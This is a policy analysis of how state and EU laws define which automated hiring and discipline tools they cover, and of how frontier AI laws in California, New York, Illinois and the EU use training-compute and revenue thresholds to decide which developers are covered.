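The share of a decision that a machine must contribute before a state law applies ranges from almost any help to nearly the whole decision, depending on the state and sometimes on which of its laws applies. Unlike inventory laws, these laws mainly cover private companies, and much of the software they deal with produces a score or ranking that a person sees before a decision is made. Some of these laws therefore include a human-involvement test, which excludes a system when a person contributes enough to the decision.

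Suppose 200 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 résumés and picks five people to interview. The employer rejects the 180 ranked lower without anyone reading their applications. The recruiter chooses the interviewees, but the software's ranking alone determines which applicants she considers.

### From "facilitates" to "solely"

| Wording | Where it appears | What a regulator must prove |
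|---|---|---|
| "Facilitates" | California's civil rights rules for employment | Someone used the output in deciding |
| "Assist" | Colorado's 2026 definition of the technology, which comes with a further test of influence | Much the same |
| "Substantial factor" | Colorado's 2024 act | The output assisted the decision and could have changed it |
| "Substantially replace" | California's privacy rules | No qualified person reviewed the output and other relevant information with the power to change the decision |
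| "Solely" | California's 2026 limits on automated firing and discipline | The employer relied on nothing but the software |

"Assist" and "facilitate" are hard to tell apart, since software that facilitates a decision also assists it. Colorado's legislature defined "substantial factor" more broadly than the term suggests, to include AI output that assisted a decision and was capable of altering the outcome. A score worth 5% of an applicant's total can alter the outcome when two applicants are nearly tied, so it would have qualified. New York City's weighting test would exempt the same score unless every other criterion counted for even less.

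As a law's wording narrows, the evidence a regulator needs shifts from the software toward the people using it. An investigator can show that a ranking program facilitates hiring with little more than the vendor's manual and proof that the recruiter opened the ranking. If the law instead asks whether the program substantially replaced the recruiter's judgment, the investigator has to find out what else she read, whether she understood the ranking and whether she could have ignored it.

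### What California's human reviewer must know and do

California's privacy agency started with a fairly wide test and ended with a narrow one. Its November 2024 draft covered technology that executed a decision, replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, which meant that a person used the output as a key factor. The final text, which the agency's board adopted in July 2025, covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that software substantially replaces people when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must do all of the following:

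1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyze the output and any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A manager who could overrule the software but doesn't know whether a score of 62 is good would fail the first requirement, and an assistant who understands the score but has been ordered to follow it would fail the third.

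The change matters most when people review everything themselves but still follow the software's output. If a recruiter read all 200 résumés but treated the ranking as her main reason for rejecting people, the 2024 draft would have covered the software. The final text probably doesn't, because its test doesn't depend on how much weight she gave the ranking.

Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* criticizes the switch from "facilitate" to "replace" for narrowing people's right to opt out of automated decisions. It adds that the earliest drafts would have protected people from any automated decision involving their location or biometric data. In the last comment period, 70 entities sent the agency 575 pages of comments, and its attorney told the board that no further changes were necessary.

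The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed references to artificial intelligence from its rules. One commenter feared that a company could then claim its product was exempt by calling it AI. The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, whatever a company calls it. This seems right, and it means the rules can cover a simple points formula if it rejects people without human involvement.

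Many employers will also be exempt because, according to Zweifel-Keegan, the rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Starting January 1, 2027, covered businesses must give notice before using the software and explain on request how they used it. They must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, unless they use the software solely to assess whether someone can do a job and it works without unlawful discrimination. An employer that uses a well-tested program to rank applicants might therefore have to explain how it used the program but not offer an opt-out or an appeal.

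### Colorado drops "substantial factor" and brings it back

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk systems. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The law exempted AI that performed narrow procedural tasks and spared some employers with fewer than 50 workers from its heavier paperwork. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to make it less burdensome.

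The act never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 30, 2026. In the spring of 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. CFO Dive reports that xAI considered the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague. The attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement, and a court order paused enforcement of the act and any replacement passed that session until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. On May 14, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

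The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), covers most of the changes. The legislature repealed the duty of care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. It kept the focus on consequential decisions, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care, and left enforcement to the attorney general. People still get a notice, a chance to correct wrong data and a chance to have a person reconsider the decision, though the act requires reconsideration only "to the extent commercially reasonable."

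The revision also widened the scope in places. It replaced "high-risk artificial intelligence" with "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), which covers software, whether or not it is AI, that uses computation on personal data to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, the new act dropped conditional exemptions for some federally regulated entities. However, insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms generally count as complying, and most health care providers have few obligations under the act.

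Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* also excludes some technologies from ADMT, including spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning. So an employer that scores applicants with a hand-written formula is probably covered if it runs the formula in a purpose-built program, but probably not if it uses a spreadsheet.

A general-purpose chatbot is excluded only if nobody marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits that use. A recruiter who pastes in 200 résumés and asks for the best 20 surely intends such a use, so her employer shouldn't be able to rely on the vendor's policy, although the vendor may not know what she did.

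The main limit on the act's scope is that the software must "materially influence" the decision, meaning its output must be a "non-de minimis factor" and must affect the outcome. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that the 2024 act required only that the output could alter the outcome, so the new test is harder to prove. For example, if a recruiter reads a résumé and rejects the applicant for lacking a required license, the software's low ranking may have made no difference.

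The legislature let the attorney general clarify "materially influence" by rule. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "de minimis." Under the first, an output is de minimis only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental. It is not de minimis merely because other factors mattered more. Under the second, an output is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor," which may be true when other information played a significantly larger role.

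Suppose a ranking supplies 20% of an applicant's final score and interviews supply 80%. The first reading covers the ranking, because 20% is plainly more than trivial. Under the second, the employer can argue that the law doesn't apply because the interviews played a much larger role. The second reading fits the statute poorly, since a factor can be more than trivial and still be far from substantial. It also restores the phrase that the legislature had just removed and gives it a more demanding meaning than it had in 2024.

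According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the department chose the second reading in its October draft. Crenshaw wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, which supported the choice. The attorney general adopted final rules on November 19.

Employers gained less from this than they might have, because the rules also include a presumption against them. According to the adopted text, quoted in the recruiting newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the state presumes that a rank, score, classification or recommendation materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the process. The employer can rebut this with evidence that, for example, the decision-maker had enough time for a real review, consulted other information and was free to reject the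 output.

Crenshaw objected to an October version of the presumption that also depended on whether the output was "consistent with the outcome." He argued that a trained reviewer might reach the same conclusion on her own, so agreement doesn't prove influence. If hiring software would reject 180 of 200 applicants, and a recruiter who never saw its output also rejected 180, the two would agree on about 82% of applicants even if their choices were unrelated, so agreement is weak evidence of influence. But a presumption only determines who has to produce better evidence, and an employer can record how its recruiters work much more easily than the state can.

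Colorado's older privacy act has a separate human-involvement test. It lets people opt out of profiling for a decision, such as one about a loan, that is "solely automated" or "human reviewed," but a company may refuse the request if the process was "human involved." Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the 2026 act doesn't explain how the two laws fit together.

### Definitions attached to discrimination law

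California's civil rights rules for employers, in effect since October 2025, use a much wider definition than the privacy agency's. They cover a computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or facilitates human decision-making about one. Human review, however thorough, doesn't take a tool out of scope, so the recruiter's ranking program would be covered even if she read all 200 résumés.

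Illinois took a similar approach with HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act effective January 2026. Employers may not use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or firing if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and may not use ZIP codes as a stand-in for such groups. They must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI for these decisions. The law defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A formula whose weights a manager chose by hand may therefore fall outside the definition. Whether a person is also involved in the decision doesn't affect whether the law applies.

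A wide definition burdens employers less here than it would in an audit law, because they already had a duty not to discriminate. An employer whose hand-written formula does not count as AI under Illinois law can still be liable if the formula unlawfully screens out women. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that California's regulators likewise say employers remain responsible for discriminatory decisions that AI made or heavily influenced.

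The drawback is that somebody has to detect the discrimination. PYMNTS reports on a Stanford University study of more than four million applications to 150 employers that used one company's hiring platform. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the software had recommended every racial group at equal rates. An individual applicant could not have seen that pattern. Illinois at least requires employers to tell applicants that they used AI, but California's civil rights rules don't require a notice.

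### California's limits on automated firing

California's legislature tried to regulate automated decisions at work more directly in 2025 with SB 7, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He was concerned about its "unfocused notification" provisions, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney tried again with SB 947. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it becomes operative on July 1, 2027.

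According to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not use an automated system to violate labor or civil rights laws, to infer an employee's protected status, or to predict and punish workers' use of their legal rights. Those bans aren't limited to particular decisions, but the law restricts reliance on software only for discipline and termination. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for those decisions. If it "primarily relies" on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker in writing. The law doesn't define "primarily." Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty.

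The corroboration may be circular, because the reviewer can use the same data that produced the output. If software flags a warehouse worker as too slow based on scanner records, a manager can corroborate that by checking the same records. This would catch an arithmetic error but not a broken scanner. The law forbids using the output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate or misleading, but she needs a reason to suspect that.

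Its rule on evidence is stronger. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the law. Workers therefore don't have to prove what a manager was thinking. However, the clause applies to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision," while the rest of the law refers to "termination." "Deactivation" usually means removing a gig worker from an app. It looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, since the same sentence later mentions termination, but an employer that fires someone could argue that the burden of proof stays with the worker.

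### The recruiter who reads 20 résumés

The laws can treat the 180 applicants whom the recruiter never considered differently from the 20 whose résumés she read.

| Law | The 180 unread applicants | The 20 whose résumés she read |
|---|---|---|
| California civil rights rules | Covered | Covered |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Covered if the software is AI | Covered if the software is AI |
| Colorado 2024 act (repealed) | Covered if the software is AI | Covered if the software is AI |
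| Colorado 2026 act | Covered | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this |
| California privacy rules | Covered if the employer meets a size threshold | Probably not covered |
| California SB 947 | Limits on reliance don't apply to hiring | Limits on reliance don't apply to hiring |

The split comes from applying the tests to each decision. No one reviewed or analyzed anything for an applicant in 150th place, so California's exception for human involvement can't apply. In Colorado, the employer would have to show that other information played a much larger role, but the recruiter looked at no other information about that applicant. Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm that represents employers, advises clients to expect Colorado's act to cover any tool that ranks or scores people.

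The recruiter read the tenth-place applicant's résumé and could have disagreed with the software. That probably takes the decision out of California's privacy rules if she understood the ranking, and it gives a Colorado employer a decent argument that Colorado's law doesn't apply either. The duties under both laws start in January, so courts haven't yet ruled on this reading. The employer would still need to notify every applicant, because it has to give notice before it uses the software and can't know beforehand who will end up in the bottom 180.

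A California employer could try to avoid this by having the recruiter open the other 180 résumés as well, which would take an hour and a half at 30 seconds each. The privacy rules require her to "analyze" what she sees but set no minimum time.

### The case for narrow tests

Business groups argue that wide tests burden software that nobody is worried about. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* warned that the August draft could cover a broad range of ordinary business activity. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, wrote that Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's and that unclear rules could disrupt routine hiring and commerce. Colorado Senate Minority Leader Lisa Frizell says in CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* that the 2024 act drove some technology businesses away.

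The complaint about cost is hard to assess in Colorado because, as Crenshaw points out, the department published no quantitative estimate. That was a failing, since companies got the final rules only six weeks before they had to comply.

The worry that a law will cover routine software is weaker in Colorado than it was in New York City's task force, because Colorado's law excludes calculators, databases, spell-checkers and routine scheduling by name. Crenshaw wanted the department to also exclude fixed "if-then" cutoffs set by people, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. But a cutoff that rejects everyone below a certain grade average also leaves no room for a person's judgment, and an applicant whose grade the system recorded wrongly needs a correction just as much.

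Companies also object to following several laws for one decision. CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce, argued that the state's 2024 draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. Some legislators have dealt with duplicate notices without narrowing the human-involvement test. In Colorado, a lender that sends a rejected borrower the federally required notice doesn't need to send a second one if the first also meets the state's requirements. SB 947 excuses employers from most other state notices that are substantially similar.

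The best argument for a human-involvement test is that it rewards companies for involving people. Crenshaw argued that companies lose a reason to pay for careful review if software stays in scope however carefully a person reviews its output. That is true of the scope clause taken alone, but the argument assumes that regulators can tell careful review from someone just clicking "approve."

People often follow automated advice even when they are free to reject it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen résumés using simulated AI recommendations. Participants who had no AI, or whose AI had no racial preference, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time. The participants were not recruiters with jobs to fill, so the figure may not apply to real hiring. But they could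 see other information and make their own choices, which is close to what California requires of a reviewer.

Deferring to software can be sensible when it is accurate, so a low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that a review was nominal. Colorado's first proposed standard had a better test, which let an employer rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. The second standard instead emphasized the reviewer's authority, her understanding of the subject and the other information she analyzed. An employer can document the first two in advance, even for a recruiter who always follows the ranking. It is harder to exaggerate the time she had, which Staney lists among the relevant evidence under the adopted rules. If she went through 180 résumés in 90 minutes, the employer would have trouble showing that she gave each applicant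 much thought.

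## How do frontier AI laws decide who is covered?

Frontier AI laws decide who is covered mainly by how much computation a developer used to train its model. The European Union sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. California and New York set it ten times higher, at 10^26, and then use annual revenue to decide which developers owe the heavier duties. Coverage doesn't depend on how customers use the model, so nobody has to determine, for example, how much weight a recruiter gave its output.

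New York's original act and a California bill vetoed in 2024 also used training cost to decide which models were covered. The New York act included some smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Both states have since adopted nearly the same rule.

### Why legislators count training compute

Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, since these laws are about dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The main reason not to, given in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), is that developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen it or caused harm with it. Developers know the training compute, the number of operations used in training, earlier because they have to plan for it.

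Compute is also loosely related to capability. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, which could do far less. But better data and methods also improve models, which can weaken the relationship over time. Belfield assumes that more compute will keep producing better models and concedes that the case for regulating by compute would be much weaker if it didn't.

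A high compute threshold also has the advantage of affecting very few companies. Belfield expected that only a handful could afford frontier training runs, and that compliance would cost them little compared with the training itself. Office spreadsheets use far fewer than 10^25 operations, so drafters avoided the problem of covering ordinary software, which had occupied New York City's task force.

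*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, compares possible thresholds by how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria, whereas the number of users is unknown until after release. But outsiders can estimate compute only if they know the model's size and training data, or what hardware the developer used and for how long.

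### Parameters times tokens

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about twice as much work to calculate how each parameter should change, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter per token.

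Two sets of figures from 2024 models show the arithmetic:

| Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above the EU line? | Above the state line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

The second row counts only "active" parameters, because some models use only some of their parameters to process each token. A developer planning the first model could have done this calculation before training began, and could also have worked out that the model would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach the state threshold.

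After training, the developer can instead calculate the total from its hardware records. If 20,000 chips each averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 100 days, the total is about 6.9 × 10^25. Lawyers write these totals in FLOP (floating-point operations), which is easy to confuse with a measure of speed. For example, *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, at one point describes the threshold as operations "per second."

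The simple formula leaves out training that happens after the first long run. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to AGORA's copy of the enacted law, *California SB 53* (2025). A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations at first and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore exceeded the threshold, possibly after releasing an early version. A company also counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a model and intends to exceed the threshold, even if the run hasn't finished.

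### How the European, California and New York rules differ

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. EU regulators can also consider measures such as a model's number of business users. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the 10^25 threshold as still in force, while the American executive order that required reports above 10^26 has been revoked.

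The table compares the EU's rules, including the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, with California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The New York column follows the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | EU AI Act and guidelines | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
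| Revenue | No test | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | Same as California |
| Model modified by another company | That company becomes responsible if it used more than a third of the original's training compute | That company is covered if it used more than 10^26 itself | Same as California |
| Model trained to imitate a larger one | No special rule, but computing used to generate training data counts | No special rule | No special rule |
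| Internal use | Covered, with narrow exceptions | Large developers must assess the risks and send the state summaries | Same as California |
| Exemptions | Models solely for scientific research, and military uses | No exempt institutions | University research and Empire AI, a research computing consortium |

The EU exempts open-source developers from some of its ordinary duties for general-purpose models, unless the model poses systemic risk. Neither state exempts open-source models.

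EU and state rules can lead to opposite results for a company that modifies an existing model. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and uses another 1.2 × 10^25 to improve it. Under the EU's guidelines, the company becomes responsible for the modified model because it added more than a third of the original amount. Neither state covers the company, because the combined total is well below 10^26. If the original model instead took 6 × 10^26 operations and the company added 1.5 × 10^26, the company appears to be a frontier developer in both states, but it stays below the EU's one-third threshold because it added only a quarter of the original amount.

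Oddly, the EU's test lets a company use more computing to modify a model without becoming responsible for it if the original was larger, though the test does adjust as models grow. Both approaches miss small changes with serious effects. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards, and someone could do this with far less computing than either rule requires.

The original developer also needs to know whether it remains responsible for a model that someone else has changed. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked legislators to state expressly that it doesn't if an unaffiliated company makes substantial changes. SB 53's definitions include no such statement. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, offered a smaller concession when she signed the RAISE Act. Her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for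 AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), said that a developer's incident report could explain what the developer didn't know about a model modified by an unaffiliated party. The amended act's reporting section doesn't include this provision, but it doesn't prevent a developer from giving such an explanation.

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, raises a similar problem. A company might spend 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model and then 2 × 10^25 on a smaller one that imitates it. The states' rules count the computing used to train each model and have no provision for distillation, so the smaller one is apparently not a frontier model. The EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, but only because 2 × 10^25 exceeds the EU's threshold, which is lower than the states'.

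Both states' laws cover models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, a large developer must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York, the state office must agree to the change. Developers have to publish a report on a new model only when they release it, so a smaller developer that never releases its model doesn't have to publish one.

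### What the 2024 veto changed

California's first attempt was SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill would also have covered modified versions on which another company had spent at least $10 million. A new state board could have updated the scope by regulation.

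The cost test protected developers who couldn't spend $100 million, but it would have exempted larger training runs as computing got cheaper. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halved, $100 million would buy 2 × 10^26 operations, so the bill would in practice have covered only models above that level, although it appeared to cover those above 10^26.

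Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought its scope was both too narrow and too broad. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he questioned whether cost and computation were the right basis for regulation. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting.

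The law he signed a year later, SB 53, does not directly fix either problem. It keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations, regardless of how people use the model. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

The list of duties changed much more. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes how the new law dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, yearly audits and pre-training rules. Developers now mainly have to publish information and report serious incidents. These lighter duties make over-inclusion less burdensome, because the developer of a harmless model has to write documents but doesn't have to build a kill switch. They don't reduce under-inclusion, which was the first fault Newsom named.

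### Why revenue replaced cost

SB 53 has two tiers. Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments.

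The revenue threshold was $100 million until amendments in September 2025 changed it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They also excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

The experts who advised Newsom had warned against tests based on a developer's size. In a passage the analysis quotes, they pointed out that small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. They also feared that such tests would cover huge companies in other industries that were only trying out AI. That second risk is small under SB 53, because a retailer with $50 billion in sales isn't covered unless it trains a frontier model.

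The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies cited the first warning in opposing the revenue test. They wanted the law to focus on a model's risk, whatever the developer's size. Their letter overstated the exclusion, since smaller frontier developers still have some duties. Removing the revenue test also wouldn't have brought in a small company whose model stays below 10^26 operations, because the compute test would still have excluded it.

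Anthropic supported the bill and its exemptions for smaller companies, arguing that these companies were less likely to build powerful models and shouldn't carry unnecessary burdens. It also wanted competitors held to practices it said it already followed, because otherwise companies might cut back on safety disclosures to compete. Anthropic therefore had relatively little to lose from the new duties, but its argument about competition doesn't depend on its motives.

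Revenue is easy to check for a company that publishes its accounts, and a developer knows on January 1 whether it exceeded the threshold. But revenue is a poor measure of how powerful a new company's models are. If a laboratory raises $2 billion from investors and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations before selling anything, it is only in the lower tier. If it then earns $1 billion in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in 2028.

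Enforcement is also weaker for the lower tier. Both states' acts impose civil penalties only on large frontier developers, up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The laboratory without sales would have to report a critical safety incident, but it wouldn't face those penalties if it failed to.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will train models just below the compute threshold or structure their businesses to keep revenue under $500 million. Moving sales to a subsidiary wouldn't work, because the law adds up the revenue of companies under common control. But an independent laboratory with a rich minority investor might stay below the revenue threshold, because the investor's revenue counts only if it controls the laboratory.

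### How New York came to copy California

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025 before California had finished SB 53, initially used developers' spending instead of their revenue to decide who was covered. An earlier Senate print of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. Developers had duties under the bill once they had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

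That version of the bill priced computing at average published cloud rates, so a company that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount couldn't use its lower costs to avoid coverage. But the developer assessed the cost itself, and its assessment had to be reasonable. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model, so a much cheaper model could be covered if its developer had spent enough overall. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version that Hochul signed in December 2025 still had the $100 million cost test and a distillation clause.

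Hochul had already agreed with legislators to change the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, adopted California's definitions almost word for word. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

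| | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Above 10^26 and $100 million in computing | Above 10^26 |
| Distilled models | Included | Not mentioned |
| Developers with the heavier duties | At least $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Above $500 million in revenue |
| Smaller frontier developers | No duties | Basic reports and incident reporting |

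Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendments narrowed the group with the heaviest duties and may make it easier to comply in several states. That is probably right overall, but the amendments also widened coverage. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations now counts however little it cost, and smaller developers have some duties. The laboratory with $2 billion in investment and no sales now owes only the basic duties, whereas under the original act it would very likely have owed the full duties if it had spent over $100 million on training.

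Dropping the distillation clause is harder to defend. The main reason seems to have been to match California, which had no such clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final act conforms to California's rule on which models are covered. Hochul's general complaint about specificity doesn't explain the change, because the earlier print defined distillation in some detail. That definition required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, and people could disagree about what counts as similar, but legislators could have clarified the wording.

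New York's act still differs in some ways. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, a condition that any widely available chatbot meets. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the cost of running the program. These filings will give the department a list of the companies that consider themselves covered, which New York City never had for employers under its hiring law. One penalty provision applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model" without a current statement. The act defines frontier models and large frontier developers but not large frontier models, so a developer might dispute which models the provision covers.

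### Illinois, Washington and California's next review

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the three laws very similar in whom they cover, and Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that Illinois uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring yearly independent audits, which California's legislature had removed from SB 53.

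Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer their models in all of them. The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. It also lets only the state regulate AI. If that provision is as broad as the firm describes, Chicago couldn't pass an algorithm law like New York City's. California's SB 53 has a narrower bar on local rules for frontier models.

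The federal government has opposed some state AI laws but has not yet displaced these three. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department announced in January 2026 that it had created one. The law firm Alston & Bird warned that challenges to the RAISE Act and other state AI laws might come soon. It said state requirements on matters such as testing thresholds and model training could be seen as "onerous and excessive" and so conflict with the order's policy. But the order doesn't repeal state laws, so a court would have to strike them down or Congress would have to override them.

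CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the core elements of the state laws, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, are influencing a possible federal bill. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, still lists all three laws as enacted.

California may be the first to change the scope of its law. By January 1, 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and the two kinds of developer. The department also published the state's empty inventory of high-risk systems, but this time it can question the definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify their answer. It may suggest capability tests as well as new numerical thresholds. The legislature would have to vote on any change.

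Newsom has reopened the question of what covered companies must do. In September, he told state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, his office announced next steps toward mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment that month, lists which companies to cover among the design choices California still faces. If the duties become heavier, a developer with $450 million in sales will have a stronger reason to stay below the $500 million revenue threshold.

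## Do compute thresholds keep catching the right models?

Fixed compute thresholds become less accurate over time. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing, so a later model may fall below the threshold even if it is as dangerous as those the law first covered. Computing also gets cheaper, so more developers exceed the threshold with models that are no longer unusual. The thresholds probably still catch most of the strongest models, because leading developers keep spending more on training. They are more likely to miss a model from a trailing developer that matches last year's leading models with less computing.

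### Avoidance and ordinary progress

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a metric partly because it is hard to game. A developer can lower its model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker. But cutting training compute without changing methods produces a weaker model, which is generally less dangerous. Heim and Koessler accept that methods improve, but call this natural progress rather than circumvention.

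The distinction between avoiding regulation and saving money makes sense but is hard to apply. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine several techniques that preserve or increase a model's abilities while using less training compute. They call the techniques potential loopholes but don't document any developer using one to escape a law. Developers have good reasons to use them even where no law applies, since a smaller model, for example, costs less to run. If a company releases a cheap and capable model, outsiders usually can't tell which motive it had.

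A developer's motive for staying under a compute threshold doesn't change how dangerous the model is, but it does affect the remedy. If a developer splits one training run into two to avoid the threshold, legislators can count the compute from both runs together. But they can't prevent people from finding algorithms that need less compute, so they have to change the threshold or supplement it with other criteria.

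### Fine-tuning and expanding an existing model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on specially chosen data. If a law counted each round of training separately, a developer could keep improving a model without crossing the threshold, as long as each round stayed below it. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, didn't make clear whether compute from separate rounds had to be added together. The EU's AI Act counts cumulative compute and mentions fine-tuning in an explanatory passage, and California's and New York's laws count a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These laws mostly close the loophole when one company does all the training.

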